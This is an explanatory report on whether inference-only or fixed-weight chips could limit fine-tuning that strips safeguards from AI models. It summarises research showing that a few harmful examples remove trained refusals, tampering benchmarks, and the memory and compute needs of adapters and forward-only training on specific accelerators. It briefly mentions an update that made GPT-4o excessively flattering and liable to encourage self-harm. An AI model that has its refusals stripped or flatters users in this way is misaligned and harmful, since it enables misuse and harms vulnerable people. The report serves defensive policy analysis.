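# Could inference-only or fixed-function hardware limit fine-tuning misuse of deployed AI models?

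## How fine-tuning removes safeguards, and where hardware might intervene

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a comparatively small amount of data. Companies and researchers use it to adapt a general model to a particular job, but it can also remove the safeguards that the model's developer trained in, so that the model answers requests it would once have refused. Ordinary use doesn't change a model, which has let designers make chips that run models quickly and cheaply but are poor at training them. A few chips have a single model built into their circuits and cannot change it at all. Designers built these chips for speed and lower energy bills. Most of what AI policy writers have said about whether such inference-only hardware would also keep people from removing safeguards appears in proposals about other subjects.

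### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). It picks one and starts again. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and as a record of what it has learned.

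Training finds a model's weights. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs, with its weights unchanged. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, a design study for a chip with fixed weights, points out that the weights are mathematical constants during inference. Yet graphics processing units (GPUs), the programmable chips that do much of the world's AI computing, keep them in rewritable memory and fetch them again for every token. The idea of limiting fine-tuning through hardware starts from the fact that inference does not require changeable weights.

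Fine-tuning does require them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write its aim as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

Here θ is the weights of the finished model, and Δθ is the change fine-tuning makes to them. Each of the m training examples has a system prompt s, a user's request u and a target answer a, and p is the probability the model assigns to the target answer. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the target answers as likely as possible. The formula has no term for whether those answers are good, so the same procedure can teach a model a company's house style or teach it to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse.

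In full fine-tuning, the update Δθ can change every weight. Adapter training keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights, whose effect the computer adds during inference. The best-known kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Adapters need far less memory to train than full fine-tuning does. They also complicate any hardware limit, because a machine that never overwrites the original weights may still run an adapter alongside them.

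Safeguards can be trained refusals or external filters. Developers build trained refusals into the weights by training the model to decline certain requests. External filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that anyone who runs the model independently can trivially disable filters, whereas safeguards inside the weights are harder to remove. Filters also do not constrain the weights themselves, a limit that *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes for two widely used filters. So once a model is running on someone else's machine, trained refusals are the main barrier to harmful answers, and fine-tuning can change them directly.

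Developers who keep control of their models combine these measures with monitoring, but even the full combination can fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records weaknesses in every system the institute had tested, although one model took its experts 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. Users can often defeat a safeguard with a cleverly worded request, and limits on fine-tuning would not affect such attacks because they don't change the model's weights.

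### The ten-example result

The fragility of trained refusals became a policy problem in October 2023, with experiments by Qi and colleagues on two models. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI kept on its own servers, where customers could pay to fine-tune the model. The other was the smallest chat version of Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, which Meta had published for download. The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4, a stronger model, graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the share of answers that received the worst grade.

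Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such answers to 1.8% of the requests. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, it gave them to 88.8%. Llama 2 went from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to about 80% with fifty. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become generally compliant rather than just memorising the training answers. The developers had used thousands or even millions of data points for safety training, and the researchers concluded that this training had changed the models only superficially.

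Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers, raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A business that adapts a model for its own customers can therefore do this without knowing it.

The experiment's most relevant detail for the hardware question is that GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on OpenAI's machines. The researchers only uploaded a file of examples, and nobody outside the company had access to the weights, so a limit on the chips in customers' hands would have made no difference. Safeguards applied by OpenAI as the operator could have. Its screening of training data missed the harmful examples, and a second set of ten examples, with no overtly harmful content, also got past every moderation tool the researchers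 tried. But when they mixed 100 safety examples into a harmful set of the same size, the rate of worst-grade answers fell from 91.8% to 23%, still far above the model's original rate. An operator can add safety examples to every customer's training data, but nobody can force a person who has downloaded Llama 2 to do so.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Both of those models are long out of date, but newer ones mostly do not hold up better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families against nine kinds of tampering, searching through 40 settings for each pairing of model and method. Each model was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing answers to harmful requests. To count, an altered model had to keep at least 90% of its original score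 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because heavy-handed tampering can wreck a model. Without that condition, one Qwen model's result on the test fell from 59% to 18%, and a model in that state may comply with everything but be of little use to anyone.

All 21 models, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 in the worst case. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. In short trials of adapter fine-tuning, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, scored 0.86 and 0.93. The trials did not include the largest open-weight models, but the results give no reason to expect that size protects them.

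In these results, adapters did almost as much damage as full fine-tuning, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.82, so a chip that blocks only full fine-tuning would prevent very little of the damage. One of the nine methods disturbed the model's internal calculations during inference without changing the weights, and its effect on the 7-to-8-billion-weight models was comparatively mild. This is modest evidence in favour of the hardware idea, since it suggests that an attacker who cannot change the weights is left with a less effective method.

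Training methods meant to resist tampering have not stopped fine-tuning from removing safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could undo the existing methods in minutes. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards and that a defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. That seems the right standard for a hardware limit too, which need not stop everyone but has to make harmful fine-tuning harder for enough people to matter.

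This is harder than it sounds because, according to the same paper, thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation. Most people who want such a model don't need to fine-tune one themselves, because someone else has already done it and shared the result. The paper also reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

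The danger of an altered text model depends on what it can do as well as on what it will refuse. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for the worst uses its staff could devise in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* found that the fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level for biology. This finding is reassuring about only one model at one date, and the reassurance won't last long, because by December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

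### Three deployment settings

A chip can only constrain the people who have to use it. Who that is depends on how the developer releases the model.

| Setting | Who holds the weights | Who chooses the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Each user |
| Developer's servers | The developer | The developer, or a cloud company it hires |
| Secret weights at the customer's site | The customer, in a form the customer cannot read | The developer or the device's maker |

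Once a model's weights are published, users can run it on their own or rented computers and can modify it first, as MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The developer also cannot take the release back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot recall copies of the larger gpt-oss model, which has more than 3 million downloads a month.

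When a model runs on the developer's servers, customers only send requests over the internet and get answers back. The developer decides whether to offer fine-tuning, what data to accept and whom to serve. The remaining dangers are theft of the weights and a fine-tuning service with inadequate checks, the problem Qi and colleagues exposed.

In the third, less familiar setting, the developer ships secret weights inside a customer's device or data centre. A phone maker might want its assistant to work offline, or a bank might refuse to send its records to an outside server. The customer physically holds the machine containing the weights, and the developer relies on that machine to keep them unreadable. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways of tying weights to hardware, in rising order of permanence: encrypting them so that only a verified, protected part of a processor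 can unlock them, making them work correctly only on one particular piece of silicon, and building them into the circuits. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes another proposal, a secure weight module, which is a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them internally. This is the only one of the three settings in which the developer can dictate the hardware to a user who might want to misuse the model.

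### The case for a hardware limit

"Inference-only hardware" can refer to two different kinds of chip. An inference accelerator is a programmable chip that runs many different models efficiently but has little or no support for training them. A hardwired chip, such as those produced by the company Taalas, has one model's weights manufactured into its circuits.

The hypothesis is that if the machine running a model cannot alter it, owning the machine is no longer enough to remove the model's safeguards. A misuser would also need a readable copy of the weights and access to a second computer that can train. Some people will have both, but many will not, so fewer people may end up with an unsafeguarded model. A chip that cannot change its model would also prevent, on that machine, the accidental damage that fine-tuning on Alpaca did to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. The hypothesis does not assume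 a perfect barrier. MacCarthy makes a similar point about safeguards in general, arguing that the possibility of someone removing them is a poor reason to leave them out.

Parts of the idea appeared in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which suggested hard-coding certain properties of the software into AI chips so that the system would break down if anyone tampered with it. A forum post, *what if we enforced ai model safety at the level of gpus*, proposes that GPUs themselves enforce safety rules for open-weight models. The closest published argument is probably in Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which holds that restricting the distribution of models does not address the fine-tuning problem and that control should move to the computing hardware. To counter safeguard removal, Gomes proposes chips that log training runs, and caps on computing for jobs without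 attestation, meaning cryptographic proof that a device is genuine and in a stated configuration. These measures apply to chips that can train models, whereas inference-only hardware would be unable to. Gomes also thinks no single layer of control is enough.

Other authors who discuss inference-only chips tend to have a different concern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers them as a way for countries to show that they are not conducting large training runs, and cautions that some existing inference chips could probably be adapted for training without much effort. Preventing safeguard removal is harder still, because a chip that is impractical for training a new model from scratch may be adequate for removing safeguards, which Qi and colleagues did with ten examples.

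Restricting the hardware that runs a model does not stop someone from altering the model on another machine. If the weights are published, one person with a training-capable computer can alter them and share the result with everyone else, and a programmable accelerator will generally run the altered weights as readily as the originals. A hardwired chip will not, but nobody with a downloaded copy has to use one. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can already refuse to fine-tune it. Restricted hardware is therefore most likely to limit misuse when a model with secret weights runs at the customer's site, as long as the weights stay secret.

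Whatever protection such hardware offers, it also has drawbacks. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warned that specialised inference chips would help bad actors do without cloud services, where others might more easily notice and stop them, and that there may be no central way to change a chip's behaviour once it has left the factory inside a product. Li concedes that updating a hardwired model means replacing the chip. A developer that discovers a flaw in such a model after sale cannot do what OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because the developer cannot change the weights any more than a misuser can.

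## What fine-tuning demands of a chip that inference does not

Running a model and training it both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Training also requires a second pass through the model in reverse, memory for many intermediate results, and changes to the weights. How much inference-only hardware could hinder fine-tuning depends on which of these extra requirements are unavoidable. Engineers have spent years reducing them so that people with ordinary computers can adapt large models, and have eliminated more of them than one might expect.

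### The inference step

Inference is a forward pass through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own tables of weights, applies some simple functions and hands the results, which engineers call activations, to the next layer. For one table of weights W and incoming activations X, the main calculation is

$$Y = XW$$

During inference, a chip can discard most activations as soon as the next layer has used them, although it caches some results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

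Since the weights W stay constant during inference, they could sit in read-only memory. They also don't have to be very precise. Developers often quantize a model for inference, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) uses a format in which each group of 64 weights shares a scale and an offset, from which the chip reconstructs approximations of the original weights.

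### The training step

A training step starts with the same forward pass, but this time the chip keeps the activations. It then calculates the loss, a single number that measures the error in the model's output. The backward pass then goes from the last layer to the first, working out how much the loss would change if each number along the way changed slightly. These sensitivities are the gradients. Writing dY for the gradient that arrives at a layer from the one above, each table of weights requires two multiplications:

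$$dX = dY\,W^{\top} \qquad\qquad dW = X^{\top}\,dY$$

The left-hand product carries the error back to the previous layer, using the transpose of the weights from the forward pass. The right-hand product gives the gradients of the weights. It depends on the activations X, so the chip must have kept them from the forward pass.

An optimizer then turns the gradients into changes to the weights. The usual choice is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to calculate how far to move the weight. Finally, the chip writes the new weights to memory, which is the only part of the step that requires the weights to be writable.

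Updating the weights also takes more precision than inference, because each training step changes a weight very little. Around 0.5, the numbers in one standard 16-bit format are about 0.0005 apart. Adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.5 therefore gives 0.5 again, even if the addition is repeated a thousand times. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large training runs into memory, describes the standard remedy, in which the chip multiplies with 16-bit weights but keeps a second copy of them in 32 bits, where the small changes can add up.

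### Counting the operations

For a model with N weights, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The backward pass takes about 4N because it computes two matrix products for every one in the forward pass. Full training therefore takes about 6N operations per token. Researchers commonly use these estimates from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and the technical report on the coding model *CWM* (2025) derives the same figure. The estimates leave out operations that depend on the text's length, which add little unless the text is very long.

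Training only an adapter brings the total down to about 4N. The original weights stay fixed, so the chip can skip dW for them. It still has to compute dX, because adapters usually sit in every layer and the error must travel back through the fixed weights to reach the early adapters. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a software guide to adapter training, accordingly puts the compute required at about 67% of what full fine-tuning needs.

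Training only an adapter saves less than the adapter's size suggests. Geyko and colleagues timed this training on a model with 3 billion weights. The adapter's own calculations and updates took about 7% of each step, and the fixed model accounted for most of the rest. Placing adapters only in the last 18 of the model's 36 blocks cut the time by roughly 40%, because the backward pass could stop halfway.

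The counts rise again if the chip lacks the memory to keep all the activations. Checkpointing keeps only some of them and recalculates the others during the backward pass. According to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), this requires an additional forward pass, which raises full training from 6N to about 8N and adapter training from 4N to about 6N. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the adapter case as three multiplications by the fixed weights: one in the forward pass, one to recalculate the activations and one in the backward pass. Inference chips are designed to do this kind of operation quickly, though the backward multiplication needs the weights in a different order.

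### Memory for a model with 8 billion weights

The difference in memory is much larger. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 GB, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. Full fine-tuning by the usual method takes 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks down the 16 bytes. The 16-bit weights and their gradients take 2 bytes each, a 32-bit copy of the weights takes 4, and Adam's two running averages take 8 in total. For the 8-billion-weight model, that is 16 GB for the weights used in the multiplications and 112 GB for everything needed to update them.

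Training can use less than the conventional 16 bytes per weight. *M+Adam* (2026), a proposal for training at lower precision, needs 9 or 10 bytes per weight, including the gradients, because it omits the 32-bit copy. The same model would then need 72 to 80 GB, still at least 18 times what inference needs at 4 bits.

Activations take up memory on top of this, and the amount depends on how much text each step processes. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Katti, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for their size. By that formula, a 7-billion-weight model training on a single passage of 2,048 tokens needs about 31 GB for activations, roughly twice the size of its 16-bit weights. With checkpointing, it would need closer to 5 GB. Geyko and colleagues found that checkpointing cut total memory from 4.7 to 2.4 GB on passages of 256 tokens and slowed training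 to about 80% of its previous speed.

### Adapters and quantized adapters

Low-rank adaptation avoids most of the 112 GB. It replaces a table of weights W with

$$W' = W + BA$$

and trains only B and A, two long, thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, meaning that B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the two thin tables contain 65,536 between them, 256 times fewer. The paper that introduced the method, *LoRA* (2021), reported that it cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10,000. The memory requirement fell by only a factor of three, because the chip still had to hold the original model.

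Quantization shrinks that remaining part. Fixed weights don't receive the tiny updates made during training, so coarse rounding harms them much less than it harms weights being trained, and the adapter can stay at higher precision. *QLoRA* (2023) combined 4-bit fixed weights with trainable adapters, which made it possible to fine-tune models of 33 and 65 billion weights on single GPUs with 24 and 48 GB of memory, respectively. In the paper's tests, the results matched those of 16-bit adapters and full fine-tuning.

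*FinLoRA* (2024), a project that adapts language models to finance, reports the memory needed to train an adapter for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The adapter had 4.7 million weights, about 0.06% as many as the model. Training it took 30.9 GB with the model stored at 16 bits per weight, 11.4 GB at 8 bits and 8.3 GB at 4 bits. Even the 70-billion-weight version needed only 42.8 GB at 4 bits, a third of what full fine-tuning of the smaller version would require.

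| Task, for a model with 8 billion weights | Memory | Operations per token | What the chip must be able to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference at 4 bits | About 4 GB for weights | 16 billion | No weights |
| Full fine-tuning | About 128 GB before activations | 48 billion | Every weight |
| Adapter, model at 16 bits | 30.9 GB, measured by *FinLoRA* | 32 billion | The adapter |
| Adapter, model at 4 bits | 8.3 GB, measured by *FinLoRA* | 32 billion | The adapter |

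Full fine-tuning thus needs about 32 times the memory that the weights take up in inference, while training a quantized adapter needs about 2 times. Short passages and checkpointing can reduce the requirement further. Geyko and colleagues trained an adapter for another 8-billion-weight model within 5.6 GB, using passages of up to 256 tokens. To prevent fine-tuning by limiting memory alone, a designer would have to leave hardly any spare memory, but users need spare memory to run the model on long documents.

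The remaining overhead comes mostly from activations, and making the adapter smaller barely reduces them. *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) calls the number of trainable weights a misleading guide to memory use. One method tested in the paper trained about 0.003% of a model's weights and still peaked at 32 GB of memory. When Katti and colleagues restricted training to 1% of a small model's weights, they saved only about 13% of the memory.

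Some models do not tolerate coarse rounding during training. Zheng and colleagues rounded the fixed weights of one recent model and measured how much an adapter's gradients differed from a high-precision reference. The error was 9% with 16-bit weights, 19% with 8-bit weights and 98% with 4-bit weights, which made the gradients useless. They attribute this to the model's recurrent layers, which carry an error made at one token into all the later ones. Keeping those layers at 16 bits and the others at 8 reduced the error to about 10%.

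Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the study behind Hugging Face's guide, found that despite these savings, adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, provided they covered all of a model's layers. They do worse when the dataset is too large for the adapter to absorb. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, even adapters of rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The company attributes this to how little information a score contains. About 320,000 graded answers to mathematics problems carry roughly 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has 3 million weights to store them.

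Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes around ten times as many chips as running the same model, whereas adapter training takes only slightly more. Adapters have therefore become the normal way to fine-tune. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of the field, calls them the standard approach and notes that individuals can adapt a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory.

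### Pre-training and fine-tuning differ in scale

Pre-training is the initial training that gives a model its general abilities, and it uses the same kind of step as full fine-tuning. The difference lies in the number of steps. Take a full fine-tune of the 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.8 \times 10^{17}\ \text{operations}$$

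At 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single data-centre GPU can sustain, the full fine-tune takes 80 minutes and training an adapter on the same text takes about 53. Pre-training the model on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.5 million times as many operations as the full fine-tune, or about 228 years at the same speed. Thinking Machines Lab says that developers train today's leading models on "tens of trillions of tokens", and those models are far larger than 8 billion weights, so the real gap is often wider.

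Developers shorten the 228 years by using many chips at once. If 10,000 chips could share the work perfectly, pre-training would take a little over eight days. If each chip were 100 times slower at training, because its designers had left out whatever makes the backward pass fast, pre-training on 10,000 of them would take more than two years. Few developers would accept that, because models go out of date within months. The fine-tune, however, would take only five and a half days on one of these slower chips.

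A handicap of 1,000 would stretch the fine-tune to 56 days, which may be an obstacle. But many fine-tunes use far fewer than 10 million tokens. Training an adapter on one million tokens would take under four days on the same chip, and Qi and colleagues' ten examples contained a tiny fraction of that many tokens. So a handicap that makes a chip useless for pre-training may only delay a small fine-tune.

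This arithmetic covers only speed. Insufficient writable memory is a stronger barrier, at least against methods that use a backward pass, because a chip without room for the activations usually cannot run the job at all, whereas a slow chip just takes longer. The person training can shorten the training passages, recalculate more activations or choose a smaller model, but each of these has a limit.

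### Training with forward passes alone

Some methods manage without a backward pass. They estimate the gradient by changing the weights slightly and seeing what happens to the loss. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, showed that an old technique of this kind could work on large language models. Their version, MeZO, uses the estimate

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(\theta + \epsilon z) - L(\theta - \epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\, z$$

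where θ is the weights, L is the loss, ε is a small number and z is a list of random numbers, one for each weight. The computer moves all the weights a little in the direction z and measures the loss, then moves them the same distance the opposite way and measures it again. The difference indicates whether going along z makes the model better or worse, and the computer adjusts the weights accordingly. It then draws a new random direction and repeats the procedure. There are no gradients to send backward, so it has no need to keep activations for every layer. It doesn't have to store z either, because it can regenerate the same random numbers from a short seed whenever it needs them.

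MeZO can fine-tune a model with billions of weights even though each random direction it tries has almost nothing to do with the best one. Classical theory predicted that the method would slow down in proportion to the number of weights. Malladi and colleagues argue that this slowdown doesn't occur in pre-trained models because their loss is sensitive to changes in comparatively few directions. MeZO worked only when the researchers worded each task as a prompt, so that the task resembled the text prediction the model had already learned.

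Their main tests used OPT, Meta's family of language models. On the 13-billion-weight version, the best variant of MeZO beat full fine-tuning or came within one percentage point of it on 7 of 11 tasks, using about a twelfth of the memory. An 80 GB GPU could train a 30-billion-weight model with MeZO, compared with a 2.7-billion-weight model using a backward pass and Adam. MeZO needed 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning, but each of its steps was faster. In their implementation, MeZO used half as many GPU-hours as full fine-tuning on the 30-billion-weight model, an advantage they attribute to the software rather than the method.

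Later papers report less favorable results for MeZO's speed and accuracy. *FZOO* (2025) says that MeZO usually needs tens of times more steps than ordinary training, and offers a variant that uses a third as many forward passes as MeZO and scores 3% higher on average. In *AdaMeZO* (2026), which also tries to improve on MeZO, plain MeZO averaged 64.8 on a set of language tasks with few training examples. Training with a backward pass averaged 73.0 but took at least four times the memory.

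The case for using such methods on edge devices (phones and other machines outside data centres) is that they fit a better model into the same memory. Katti and colleagues calculate that forward-only training can fit a model at least twice as large, and that the advantage grows with the length of the text. They trained a 4-billion-weight model with MeZO and a 0.6-billion-weight model with a backward pass, both to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. The larger model scored 82.0% using 12.5 GB, and the smaller one scored 78.2% using 24 GB. Both ran on an H100, a data-centre GPU, so the results give little indication of how long training would take on a small device. They also report no score for the larger model before training, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from MeZO and how much from its size.

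A more basic problem is that many of these comparisons leave out checkpointing, the simplest way to save memory with a backward pass. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) included it in *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, where they trained adapters for a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to sort news articles into four categories. The model's accuracy was 23.5% before training. Training with a backward pass and checkpointing used 11.7 GB and raised it to 94.2%. Basic forward-only training used 6.0 GB and reached 73.6%, and MeZO, with its task prompts, reached 80.5%. The forward-only methods halved the memory and still improved the model a good deal, but they left it considerably less accurate than training with a backward pass did.

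The forward-only methods also used more computation in total. One forward-only step took about two-thirds as many operations as a checkpointed step, consistent with the earlier counts of 4N operations per token for two forward passes and 6N for adapter training with recalculation. But the basic forward-only method needed 8,700 steps to converge, compared with 1,500 for training with a backward pass, so it used 3.8 times as many operations overall. Averaging several random directions in each step raised accuracy on the news task to 86.7% but required ten times as much computation per step.

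On harder tasks, the forward-only methods sometimes achieved very little. Llama 3.1 solved 27.3% of a set of school mathematics problems before training, 36.3% after basic forward-only training and 54.3% after training with a backward pass. Panchal and colleagues found that MeZO raised its score only from 51.6% to 58.2% on the same yes-or-no questions that Katti and colleagues used, while Katti and colleagues report 82.0% for a model half the size. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the teams used different models and Panchal and colleagues trained very small adapters, while Katti and colleagues updated every weight. But they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the model and the settings. Zheng and colleagues also found that MeZO helped little. When three models of 2 to 4 billion weights tagged films in line with users' past choices, they scored 32% to 37%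 without training, 35% to 38% with MeZO and 58% to 61% with a backward pass.

On current evidence, forward-only training needs close to the same amount of memory as inference, but it is a slow and unreliable substitute for backpropagation on ordinary tasks. It also still has to write to the weights it trains. MeZO changes each of these weights four times per step: once in each direction to measure the loss, once to return to the starting point, and once to make the update. If it trains only an adapter, the original weights can stay read-only, but the adapter still needs writable memory and the chip has to be able to apply it.

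Fine-tuning also needs weights fine-grained enough to accept small changes, which a heavily compressed model's are not. *TerMeZO* (Sifaou, Katti and colleagues, 2026) worked with BitNet models, whose main weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Rounding would erase a small change to such a weight, so training uses a full-precision copy, and even MeZO then takes much more memory than inference. TerMeZO updates only the weights whose underlying values are close to flipping. In tests on models with 1 to 3 billion weights, it performed as well as or better than MeZO applied to all the weights, while using substantially less memory.

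## Inference accelerators and the chips in phones and laptops

Fine-tuning needs writable memory, numbers precise enough to register small changes and, for the methods that work best, a backward pass. Several companies sell programmable inference chips that are weaker than a GPU in at least one of these respects. How well such a weakness would prevent training depends on whether it comes from the chip's circuits or its software. A circuit limit, such as too little memory, lasts as long as the chip does. With a software limit, the manufacturer's tools lack a feature that an outside programmer may be able to add, and once one person has published the code, everyone else can use it.

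### How designers specialize a chip for inference

Simpler arithmetic saves silicon and power. A circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so an 8-bit multiplier takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one. Training needs more precision than inference, so a chip that handled only 8-bit integers would be poorly suited to fine-tuning. Few designers build such chips, because parts of many models need a wider range of values even during inference. Groq's, Amazon's and Apple's inference chips all support a 16-bit floating-point format, which is similar to scientific notation. Developers have also learned to train with shorter numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions that Inflection AI used 8-bit numbers to train a large language model in 2023, and rates precision as an unreliable way to tell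 training from inference.

When a GPU generates text for one user, fetching the weights from separate memory chips usually takes longer than the arithmetic. To reduce this delay, some inference chips keep the weights in SRAM, a very fast kind of memory on the chip itself. SRAM takes up so much silicon that each chip holds only a few hundred megabytes, which leaves little room for activations and gradients.

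An inference accelerator can also omit most of the circuits that a GPU uses to select the next operation while a program runs. To make this possible, its compiler, the program that translates a model into the chip's instructions, works out the whole order of operations beforehand. A compiler could also schedule training in advance, because a training step is about as regular as an inference step. It carries out the same operations on tables of the same sizes every time, and only the numbers in them change.

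Compilers for inference hardware are the more immediate obstacle. They typically take a finished model and produce instructions only for the forward pass, sometimes with the weights built in as constants. Someone who wants to run a backward pass has to find another way to specify it for the chip, and the difficulty varies widely between products.

### Groq's processors

Groq designed its chip, the Language Processing Unit (LPU), around on-chip memory and scheduling operations in advance. Each first-generation chip has 230 MB of memory, according to Groq's product brief (2024). Holding a model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits per weight would therefore take 35 chips. Full fine-tuning of that model by the usual method would need 128 GB of memory before counting activations, or more than 550 chips.

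This circuit limit is real, but it only constrains someone with few chips. Groq supplied the chip as part of a cluster and gave each one 16 direct links to others. The current version, which NVIDIA sells as the Groq 3 LPU, has 500 MB of SRAM per chip and comes 256 to a rack. NVIDIA puts the total at 128 GB of SRAM per rack, which happens to match the 128 GB above, and adds 12 TB of ordinary memory. Anyone with enough LPUs to run a large model at full speed therefore has a good deal of memory for training, at least for adapters. A person with a single chip could neither fine-tune nor run a large model in its SRAM, because the model would not fit.

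The number formats Groq's chip supports do not rule out training. Groq's brief lists 32-bit floating point alongside 8-bit integers, and an older Groq paper presented this mixture as a way to train and run models on the same device. But training needs more than suitable formats, so this is much weaker evidence than a measured training run would be.

Scheduling is probably where the LPU differs most from a GPU. ServeTheHome, a technology site reporting from the Hot Chips 2026 conference, describes the Groq 3 LPU as fully deterministic, with no branching and with scheduling done in software. NVIDIA also says the compiler controls compute, memory and communication. The order of operations is therefore fixed while a program runs, but it is set by the compiler, not by the wiring. Groq's *What is a Language Processing Unit?* calls the design a programmable assembly line with a compiler that does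 not depend on the model. Building a compiler that could also schedule a backward pass would take a lot of engineering, but nothing in these descriptions shows that the circuits would prevent it.

The question hardly matters for NVIDIA's current product, because the LPUs work alongside GPUs. NVIDIA says that its Rubin GPUs and the LPUs jointly compute every layer of a model. A data centre that installed this system only for inference would therefore also have GPUs that can train models.

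### AWS Inferentia

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers one line of chips for inference, called Inferentia, and another for training, called Trainium. But AWS lists the same processing core, NeuronCore v2, for the second generation of Inferentia and the first generation of Trainium.

AWS's *Inferentia2 Architecture* describes a chip with two of these cores, 32 GiB of memory, and support for both 16-bit and 32-bit floating point. The chip can also run operations that users write themselves. Its memory would be enough to train an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model, even at 16 bits per weight, if the software used memory as efficiently as *FinLoRA*'s did on a GPU. The chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 190 trillion operations a second. At a tenth of that speed, training the adapter on 10 million tokens would take less than five hours.

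Much of the difference between the two product lines is in the software and instructions AWS provides. Its documentation lists training examples for the first Trainium machines and only inference examples for the Inferentia2 ones. AWS tells Trainium customers that they can fine-tune a model trained on another platform, as long as the chip supports the model's operations and number formats. Fine-tuning is therefore an official use of the core that Trainium shares with Inferentia2.

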